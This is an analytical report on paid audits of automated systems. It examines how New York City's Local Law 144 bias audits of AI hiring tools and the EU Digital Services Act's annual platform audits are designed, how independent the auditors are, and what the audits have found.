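DCWP's rules require audits to use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rules therefore let employer A either contribute its 350 records and publish the pooled ratio of 0.96, or pay for its own audit and publish 0.75. The employers in a pool don't need to have used the tool to fill similar jobs.

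A reasonable argument for pooling is that small samples are noisy. Employer A's gap between men and women falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. But pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. If one employer selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and women mostly apply to the second, the pooled ratio for women will be low even if both employers treat men and women the same.

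Still, real hiring data suggest that pooling can hide substantial disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses pymetrics' records for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. With all the applications pooled, every racial group had a ratio above 0.8. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure bias position by position, and they note that the city's own example of a bias audit appears to merge positions and even employers.

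If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data, which can come from anywhere other than real use of the tool. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and how it was produced. DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any standard for test data, so the auditor decides when to use it and whether it is good enough.

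An audit can also rely on test data because the employer never asked applicants about their race or sex. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these from other information, such as names, but allows them to use test data instead. An employer that collects no demographic data may therefore never have to publish how real applicants of different races fared.

Eightfold had too little data on race for its interviewing software, so it tested the software on simulated applicants. A language model played candidates with personas such as "anxious" or "evasive", and the only sign of a candidate's race was the name. Each of seven racial groups had 238 simulated candidates, and the impact ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. BABL AI cautioned that real interviews might differ, but gave the software a pass. The test gives some evidence that names do not affect the software's results, but much weaker evidence about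 real applicants, who may also differ in how they speak and describe their experience.

### Leaving data out

Employers can limit an audit's historical data to a particular region or period, and DCWP asks only for an explanation in the audit. This can be reasonable, for example if the vendor replaced the model in June and earlier results no longer describe it. But an employer could also leave out a quarter with bad results, and readers of the summary would see the dates covered but not the results for the missing months. The data may also come from outside New York. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the mix of applicants in some published audits suggested this, and recommends requiring data relevant to the city.

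The auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In DCWP's example of a pooled audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women. They make up less than 1 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor could have omitted their ratio. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, which shows why statisticians distrust such small numbers. The summary must still give an omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. But if auditors never combine several years of data, small groups may never get a meaningful test.

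### No ratio counts as failing

Local Law 144 does not require employers to respond to audit results, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly. In another of DCWP's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer would meet its duties under the law by publishing that figure and giving the required notices. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing a low ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Under BABL AI's criteria, a company can likewise pass with a ratio below 0.8 if it explains the ratio.

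The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the omission of age, disability and pregnancy partly to industry lobbying. Auditors can test for more than the legal minimum. BABL AI's report on the interviewing software, for instance, includes results by age but not disability.

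An auditor also doesn't have to examine validity, meaning whether people who do well on the tool do well in the job. With enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would usually have impact ratios close to 1.

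## What have employer-paid bias audits in New York City produced?

New York City keeps no public register of bias audits, so anyone counting them has to search employers' websites one at a time. Two research teams have done this extensively since Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Both found few audits, and neither could determine how many there should have been.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

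*Null Compliance* covers 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of 511. The list combined employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, the 100 top-ranked internship providers, and any employer whose audit the researchers had already found in a pilot search. It left out employers based far from New York. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, without applying for any jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which produced two more audits.

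Eighteen employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted the notice that applicants are supposed to get. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised these rates. But the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they may have missed documents that were hard to find on large websites.

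The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have a finished audit that it chose not to publish. Only some of these are breaches, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

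Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not cover them. Another said it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools because of the law, even though the city had not enforced it.

After the city narrowed the law's definition in April 2023, some employers decided it no longer covered them. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, said several clients then put their audits aside, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that September. The clients argued that their recruiters had enough say in hiring decisions to exempt them. A lawyer in the same article said some companies may have relied on a bolder argument, that "publishing" an audit means showing it to candidates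 and not to the public.

### What the published numbers show

The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, because some shared a vendor's audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. *Null Compliance* describes this as surprising, because auditors had said in interviews for a companion study that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fail the 0.8 test. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and the employer did not reply to the researchers.

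Withholding a bad audit could be a rational choice, since the city's fines are small next to the cost of a discrimination lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later assembled a larger collection. They searched careers pages, auditors' websites, other researchers' lists and search engines for more than a year, and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits.

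That figure is much higher than nine ratios in 386, and much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one doing so in a full audit would be 1 − 0.977²³, or about 41 per cent.

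Small samples also produce low ratios. Fleischer-Black compared five of the earliest audits and found that employers with more applicants reported better results. The bank Morgan Stanley had 263,064 applications and no ratio below 0.90. The Hartford, an insurer, had about 140 applications for each of two jobs and ratios as low as 0.33. Its audit warned that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless".

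Missing data is a more serious problem, because it can hide a disparity even in a large sample. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, while another 50 applicants have not stated their race. If all 50 are Black and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 45 of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.60. If the tool instead selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.27.

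Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they spread those applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Under either assumption, a published ratio of 0.90 is less reassuring than it looks, and 83 per cent of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants.

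The audits that used test data, 16 per cent of the reports, could be even worse. In one, the auditor scored fake applicants with a random number generator, so the results did not measure the tool being audited. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

### Three firms wrote more than half of the reports

Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each prepared 20 per cent of the 44 reports and BABL AI prepared 16 per cent, so the three firms together prepared about 25.

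These are shares of published reports, and the firms' shares of audit work or fees could be quite different. If two employers post the same vendor's audit, it counts as two reports. Several of DCI's reports for different employers, nearly all on HireVue's software, appear to contain identical results. The search method may also have favoured some firms, because when the researchers found one audit on an auditor's website, they often found others there.

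Concentration alone does not make an auditor dependent on its clients. A firm that audits for many employers can lose one without much harm. But if most of those employers use the same vendor's software, and the vendor arranges the audits, the auditor could lose most of its clients at once. Determining whether any of the three firms is in this position would require figures for its income from each client.

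There is little sign that employers change auditors to get better results. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, almost all by the same auditor. This is only weak evidence of good behaviour, since an employer that chose a lenient auditor would have no reason to switch. The employers behind the other 12 reports may have stopped using the tool, ignored the yearly audit requirement, or posted a new audit where nobody found it.

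### What people in the audit business said

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked under the law for the companion study, *Auditing Work*, after sending 42 invitations. Some interviewees conducted audits, while others prepared companies for them, gave legal advice or certified that someone else's audit was done properly. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to take part, and those who did were describing their own conduct, so the interviews may well make the audit business look better than it is.

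Their most concrete complaints were about getting data. The vendor often holds the data, but the law doesn't require it to hand the data over. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors. Two others said confidentiality agreements between clients and vendors had kept necessary data from them. Clients could be reluctant too, although one interviewee said some gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

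Auditors who did get the data had a lot of freedom in using it. One said the city gives little guidance on sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. Others reported that people in the business still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

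Clients wanted ratios above 0.8. Nine interviewees brought up the 0.8 threshold and treated it as a flawed target they had to address to satisfy clients. One compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, with clients first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data. Another, whose firm helps companies prepare for audits, did not think the firm had to satisfy applicants' needs as well as the client's.

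The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Only two said the fee itself might be a problem. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client, and one argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an auditor should assess the tool and offer no advice. Two of these refused to call themselves auditors and instead sold preparation and advice, which they said paid better. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with.

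A few employers had gone further and let another of their own departments do the audit, reasoning that the department was independent. This appears to conflict with the city's rules on independence. Groves and colleagues blame such confusion largely on the law's vague definition of an independent auditor and a lack of professional oversight.

### The Comptroller looked at the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how public agencies perform, reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which presumably benefits if stricter enforcement leads more employers to buy audits.

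DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. One company can have several violations, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

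The 32 companies came from the Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had already published audits, so they were not a cross-section of New York employers. The Comptroller's staff therefore found these problems among companies that had made some effort to comply, and the comparison does not show how many others should have published an audit and had not. It does show that DCWP's reviews missed a lot. According to DLA Piper, the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

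DCWP relies mostly on complaints and receives very few. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but a rejected applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved. Complaining by phone was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

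DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because an agency that seldom looks for violations is unlikely to find many. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department promised to track complaints, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It would not study why complaints are so rare or set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all of the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might look into some.

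Sources disagree about whether DCWP can act without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gave it no such power, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. The Comptroller found that enforcement actions had been rare, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of none as of mid-2025.

This may be changing. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement because the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and data analysis division. It advises them to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October 2026 Levine set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws against technology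 companies. The city has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research into how these tools affect employees. But Levine's department will have to divide its attention between bias audits and its work on hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### How much of this comes from payment?

Clients in New York do not appear to be simply buying good results. Over half of the published audits contain at least one ratio that the client would probably have liked to be higher. DCI, which prepared The Hartford's audit, also prepared one for the snack maker Frito-Lay that reported ratios of 0.62 and 0.65. If clients are withholding finished audits, the most likely reason is that they disliked the results they had paid for. The prescribed formula probably helps keep auditors from favoring clients,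 because it leaves them little discretion in the calculation.

Payment could still influence the choices that come before the arithmetic, such as which data to use. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law does not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Published audits reveal little about how auditors make these choices. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The absence of published failures could mean that the auditor is lenient, or that it is strict but its clients publish only the audits their tools pass.

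The shortage of audits has at least three explanations that do not require a lenient auditor. Employers may be hiding bad results, they may believe that the law does not cover them, or they may be ignoring a law that nobody enforces. These explanations, and the possibility that auditors are lenient, lead to different predictions:

| Main cause | What inspectors would find in company records | What employers would do after a well-publicised fine |
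|---|---|---|
| Employers hide bad audits | Finished audits with lower ratios than the published ones | Post audits dated before the fine, or stop using the tools |
| Employers think they are exempt | Legal advice to that effect, and recruiters who often depart from the tool's ranking | Change little, unless the city rejects their reading of the law |
| Employers ignore the law | Covered tools and no audit | Commission new audits |
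| Paid auditors are lenient | Ratios that fall when an auditor chosen by the city analyses the full records | Post more audits, with ratios as high as before |

The dates on any newly posted audits would be especially useful, because they would show which employers already had an unpublished audit and which had never bought one before. Claims of exemption can also be checked. If an employer says its recruiters make the decisions, but they almost never interview anyone with a low score, the tool's scores probably determine most of those decisions.

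*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* proposes that regulators examine a small random sample of audited tools in depth, running each tool with its developers and auditors to verify the data. This would discourage employers and vendors from supplying doctored data. But the city would also have to sample employers that have posted nothing in order to learn about hidden audits and doubtful exemptions.

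Even a random check that exposed lenient audits would not show whether payment caused the leniency, because the employer both pays the auditor and chooses it. The city could separate the effects of payment and choice by assigning auditors at random while still billing employers. If the assigned auditors reported lower ratios than the employers' own auditors did from the same records, the choice of auditor would matter even with the employer still paying. The city could also pay the fees itself and let employers choose their auditors. In either trial, two auditors could analyse the same existing hiring records, so no employer would have to change how it hires.

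## What rules bind the auditors that large platforms hire under the Digital Services Act?

The DSA gives auditors much stronger rights than New York City's hiring law does. A large platform must open its systems to an auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, not just a summary. But the platform still chooses the auditor and supplies the benchmarks on which the auditor bases its criteria.

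Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Independent audit* reproduces, sets out the main duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) adds the detailed procedure.

### Which services need an audit, and what they owe the auditor

Online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large" must pay for an audit at least once a year. The Mozilla Foundation gives the threshold as 45 million users in the EU. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 23 in the second round of audits.

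The audit covers every duty in the DSA's third chapter. These include handling complaints and reports of illegal content, disclosing how adverts and recommender systems work, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as risks to fundamental rights or public health. The audit also covers any promises the platform has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct and crisis protocols. A platform can divide the work among several auditors but cannot leave out a duty, whereas HireVue and ORCAA could choose to examine only one use of HireVue's software.

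Before the auditor starts, the platform must describe its internal controls, decision-making and algorithmic systems. During the audit, it must give the auditor access without undue delay to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its IT systems, test environments, premises and staff. The Commission adds that platforms should not use contract terms or incentives to influence the auditor's methods or conclusions.

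The duty to give auditors access extends to subcontractors. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, objected in its *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023) that a platform often cannot open a supplier's systems without the supplier's consent. The Commission kept the duty. In New York, by contrast, vendors can refuse to give auditors their data.

Auditors also need the resources and skills to use the access they are given. In *Feedback on the European Commission's draft procedures on conducting independent audits*, Aade, Annabell and colleagues (2023) doubted that more than a very few organisations had the computing power and expertise to test a platform's activity fully.

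### The independence conditions

Article 37 requires the auditor to have no conflict of interest with the platform or any company connected to it. It then sets three specific conditions.

The first concerns consulting and other non-audit services. In the 12 months before the audit begins, the auditor must not have sold the platform any such services related to the matters audited, and it must promise not to sell it any for 12 months after the audit ends. The Commission's examples include advising on internal controls, training staff, maintaining software, moderating content, and checking DSA compliance for the platform's internal use. The customary wait in certification is two years.

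Unrelated work, such as tax advice, does not break this condition, though a large contract might still create a conflict of interest. The Commission also says that auditing a platform's accounts should not disqualify a firm, so one firm can be paid for both audits. The Commission's definition of an auditing organisation covers the firms the platform contracts and their subcontractors, but does not mention sister firms in the same international network.

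An auditor also cannot audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years. A firm hired for the first audit could therefore be rehired for the next nine annual audits. The DSA sets no minimum term, so a platform can replace its auditor after a single critical report.

Finally, the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result, a ban that New York's rules lack. But Article 37 does not limit the size of the fee or its share of the auditor's income, so only the general ban on conflicts of interest could address an auditor's dependence on a client's fees.

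The auditor must also have proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics, shown in particular by following a code of practice or suitable standards. When several firms share an audit, each must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm can bring in specialists in recommender systems.

Mozilla, writing before the Commission published its draft rules, thought that platforms paying for audits "isn't inherently bad", because conditions like these are meant to prevent conflicts of interest. It worried more that auditors might approve what platforms reported about themselves without checking it, or examine only areas where platforms had already disclosed something. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *The DSA's Delegated Acts should strengthen a diverse auditing ecosystem* (2023) was more critical of the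 payment itself, because auditors may be tempted by repeat business. The three conditions do little about this, since an auditor can meet all of them and still want to be hired again the next year. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics proposed that some of the supervisory fees platforms pay should fund audits by researchers and non-profit groups that have no contract with the platform.

### The platform checks its own auditor

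The platform must check that an auditor meets the conditions before hiring it. The platform's compliance officers should be able to review that decision, according to the memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). No outside body has to approve the auditor first.

Few commenters on the draft liked this. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked "Who audits the auditors?" and pointed out that the DSA has a far more elaborate system for vetting researchers who want platform data. *Auditing platforms under the DSA* (Jaursch, Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a response from the think tank SNV, now called interface, asked the Commission to explain more clearly how platforms should judge auditors' independence. CCIA Europe thought the responsibility was too great a burden for platforms to carry alone, and wanted them to be able to rely on certificates, accreditation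 and auditors' own declarations. The final rules accept certificates and declarations as evidence but still require the platform to do the checking.

The next year's auditor then checks whether the previous audit followed the rules, including those on independence. If the platform keeps the same auditor, it has to judge its own independence and explain how it stayed objective, which is a clear case of the self-review threat. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that 17 of the first 19 services kept their auditor for the second round.

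CCIA Europe complained that the draft did not specify what would happen if an auditor turned out to be unqualified. The final regulation doesn't either, so it is unclear whether the platform would need a new audit. Since Article 37 puts the duty on the platform, the Commission could presumably treat hiring an unqualified auditor as the platform's infringement. Neither text sets a penalty for the auditor.

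### From contract to risk analysis

A platform and its auditor sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, sets a timetable and explains how they will settle disputes. The auditor must attach the agreement to its report, and this disclosure has already proved useful to outsiders. For example, Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, quotes an agreement between Meta and the accounting firm EY under which EY would give no "opinions of legal interpretation".

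For each duty, the auditor next estimates the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. It considers how likely this kind of service is to break the rule, how likely the platform's internal controls are to miss errors in the information it provides, and how likely the auditor is to miss them too. If many of the video platform's users are children, the auditor should work harder on child safety than it would for a hotel-booking site.

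### The platform's own benchmarks

Many DSA duties depend on words such as "timely" or "frequently", which the law does not quantify. As Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, financial auditors can use standards developed over decades, but platform auditors had nothing comparable. The Commission's solution was to have each platform tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and to have the auditor base its criteria on them.

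Holznagel gives examples from Facebook's first audit. Facebook took "timely" handling of users' complaints to mean within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the region concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Readers know about it only because the audit report had to disclose it, which is one advantage of the arrangement.

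Platforms and auditors had both wanted something like this. The Commission received 44 replies to its draft audit rules between 5 May and 2 June 2023. CCIA Europe argued that professional standards forbid auditors to give legal advice, and that reports would be inconsistent if each firm interpreted the law for itself. Audit firms told the Commission that they would struggle to set criteria without benchmarks from platforms or third parties, and that setting them might compromise their independence.

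But some auditors also saw a danger in letting platforms set the criteria. The accounting firm Mazars (2023) wanted the Commission or an independent body to write common criteria as soon as possible, with auditors using each platform's own criteria until then. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* reports that the European Contact Group, which represents six of the largest accounting networks, warned that criteria developed by platforms could be highly subjective. The final regulation adopted the temporary arrangement Mazars had proposed, but set no date for replacing it.

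Deloitte told platforms in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. It added that auditors could still comment on a platform's benchmarks, and that managers could discuss with their chosen auditor what kind of comment the auditor might make and when. That discussion could easily conflict with the rule against influencing the auditor's conclusions.

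Holznagel rejects Deloitte's reading because Article 37 tells auditors to assess compliance with the DSA, not with a platform's interpretation of it. On this view, the platform's benchmarks can help decide what to measure, but the auditor must still work out what the law requires. Holznagel sees disagreement among auditors as a strength because it gives regulators and platforms several views of an unsettled law.

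The regulation's preamble counts against the argument from Article 37, though that argument seems strong. It says that an auditor who finds a platform compliant by the platform's own benchmarks, but wants to comment on those benchmarks, should conclude "positive with comments". An auditor could therefore criticise a lax benchmark without finding that the platform broke the law. This matters less for systemic risks, where the auditor must also examine whether the platform's measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

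### Testing and conclusions

The auditor designs its own tests and chooses its own samples. For every duty, it must test the platform's internal controls and analyse evidence of compliance. For complaints, it might check that the system alerts staff when the 72-hour limit is near, and compare the platform's reported response times with its logs. It must also test compliance directly, perhaps by filing complaints itself, but only if it has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. Commission guidance that points to a risk can raise reasonable doubts.

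Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. Mazars had asked for a lower level in the first year, while auditors and platforms learned how to do this work. The Commission refused. For the complaints rule, the possible conclusions are:

| What the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The platform meets its 72-hour benchmark, and the auditor has no comments | Positive |
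| The platform meets the benchmark, but the auditor thinks 72 hours is too slow | Positive with comments, if the auditor follows the preamble |
| The platform regularly takes longer than 72 hours | Negative |
| The records are too incomplete to tell | No conclusion, with an explanation |

Accountants call the last of these a disclaimer of opinion. Auditors have also issued disclaimers because the Commission was already investigating the platform, although Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this.

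The auditor then gives an overall opinion on whether the platform met its legal duties. A single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, which CCIA Europe called disproportionate. This rule also makes the overall opinion rather uninformative, since a platform that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails 20. Read literally, the rules allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments" if the auditor reached at least one "positive with comments" conclusion and no negative ones, even if it issued disclaimers instead of conclusions on the hardest questions.

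### What the platform does with the report

Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken. Mazars noted that the draft did not say whether anyone would audit the implementation report. The next year's audit should cover at least part of that report, because it must assess whether the platform complied with Article 37.

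The auditor delivers its report to the platform, which passes it to the Commission and to the national regulator in the country where the platform is based. Within three months of receiving the report, the platform must publish it together with its implementation report and its own risk assessment. Meta published only its own summary of Foley Hoag's India assessment, which it could not lawfully do with a DSA audit.

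The platform can still remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that might endanger its security, public security or its users. In 2023 AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics expected heavy redaction and wanted oversight of it. In *Audit reports under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission now tells platforms to redact only in exceptional cases, to black out text visibly instead of deleting it, and to justify every redaction to the regulators. It warns that unjustified redactions may themselves infringe the DSA.

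## What have platform-paid audits found, and what happened to a critical auditor?

Platforms published the first DSA audit reports in late 2024, and almost every auditor had found at least one breach. According to a comparison by KPMG, one of the auditors, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services without a negative conclusion. One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the other 18 services formally failed their audits.

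Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits, by Albert's count. EY alone did about half, including those of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, one of the busiest bias auditors in New York City.

### Breaches that showed up in the records

Zornetta read all 19 reports, focusing on the platforms' duties to publish information about how they moderate content. The accounting firms had found errors. Zalando, an online fashion shop, published figures that did not match its internal data. Booking.com published wrong figures for the orders it received from national authorities about unsafe or illegal products. YouTube must send explanations of its moderation decisions to a public EU database, and it missed its own four-day deadline for 14 per cent of them.

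By Zornetta's count, Deloitte found Booking.com in breach of 17 of the 80 requirements that applied to it and could not reach a conclusion on another 30. FTI found nine breaches at X. These counts are rough. Zornetta's table records no breaches for ten of the 18 services where KPMG found some, presumably because Zornetta and KPMG classified partial failures differently.

The second round, published in late 2025, had similar results. Of the 23 services that needed an audit, 19 received negative opinions, according to Compact. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not yet published their audits. Platforms most often failed in their duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they had decided and how to contest the decision. KPMG found negative conclusions on this duty in 43 per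 cent of the reports. Auditors found problems with terms and conditions, reporting tools and transparency reports in both years, so the first round of audits had evidently not fixed them.

These findings are evidence against the simplest worry about client-paid auditors, that they would approve everything. But auditors can easily establish most of these breaches from records, for example by checking whether a platform sent a notice or whether two figures match. A negative opinion also does a platform little harm when nearly every competitor has one.

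### Approving the process for systemic risks

The duties to assess systemic risks (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35) are much harder to audit. In the first round, X was the only service to receive a negative conclusion on either article. Four others (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received disclaimers instead of conclusions. The rest got mostly positive conclusions, with or without comments.

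Albert's explanation is that most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, not whether the assessment was any good. For example, platforms must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this requirement. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do the extra assessment, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. That would have required them to decide what "critical impact" means.

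Their caution leaves the platform to set the standard for its own risk management, though it is understandable given the lack of settled benchmarks. Holznagel found the same pattern in EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected how YouTube scored the likelihood and severity of each risk, but the audit report gives little sign that EY formed its own view of the risks.

Auditors were just as cautious about algorithms. EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel reasonably replies that this is a reason to examine them.

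Holznagel also gives an example of what an auditor can miss this way. Large platforms must offer users a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but did not keep it on after users selected it. EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had never worked out what the law requires beyond offering the option.

### Same duty, different tests

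*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four first-round audit reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. Two researchers read each report in full, and the team compared how the auditors had checked users' control over recommendations, the ban on showing children adverts based on profiling, and the ban on targeting adverts using sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation.

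The auditors' methods varied widely, even within one firm. EY tested whether YouTube's recommendation settings worked by comparing the recommendations before and after changing the settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the settings existed and were easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems.

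Protecting children depends on how a platform determines a user's age. EY said it had validated YouTube's method "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure. Facebook and Instagram relied on the age users gave, and EY accepted this. The checks on sensitive data could also miss a lot. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked adverts that used forbidden keywords, but this test would not detect an advertiser who reached the same people through their behaviour on the app.

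Solarova and colleagues noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its own work, while the other platforms received positive conclusions on evidence that was no stronger. If this pattern is general, auditors have a bad incentive, because they can please their clients by being vague about what they failed to check. But three of the four reports came from EY, so the pattern may just reflect a difference between two firms. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports and did not include FTI's audit of X.

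They recommend that auditors create simulated users, vary their age or behaviour, and record what the platform shows them. For example, comparing a 15-year-old's account with an otherwise identical adult's could show whether adverts are targeted to the child's interests. Auditors would not have to rely on the platform's own account of this, and the DSA already gives them the access they need.

Zornetta reached a compatible conclusion about transparency duties in a larger study. Most auditors relied heavily on the platform's own documents, and few compared its transparency report with its entries in the EU database. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its transparency report, so Deloitte could not verify the figures. Zornetta adds that the audits covered different periods, and that FTI and Holistic AI did not use the international assurance standard the accounting firms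 followed. These differences make it risky to rank platforms or auditors by their results.

### Silence during investigations

Auditors issued all four disclaimers on systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating those services. The European Contact Group, the accounting networks' industry body, had advised in a position paper that auditors should in many cases not reach a conclusion on a duty under investigation. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the group. EY left out 14 of the DSA's provisions for Facebook, including ones on complaints, the protection of children and researchers' access to data. KPMG left out six for TikTok and, by Zornetta's count, 19 for AliExpress.

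The European Contact Group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if they clear a platform and the Commission then finds a breach.

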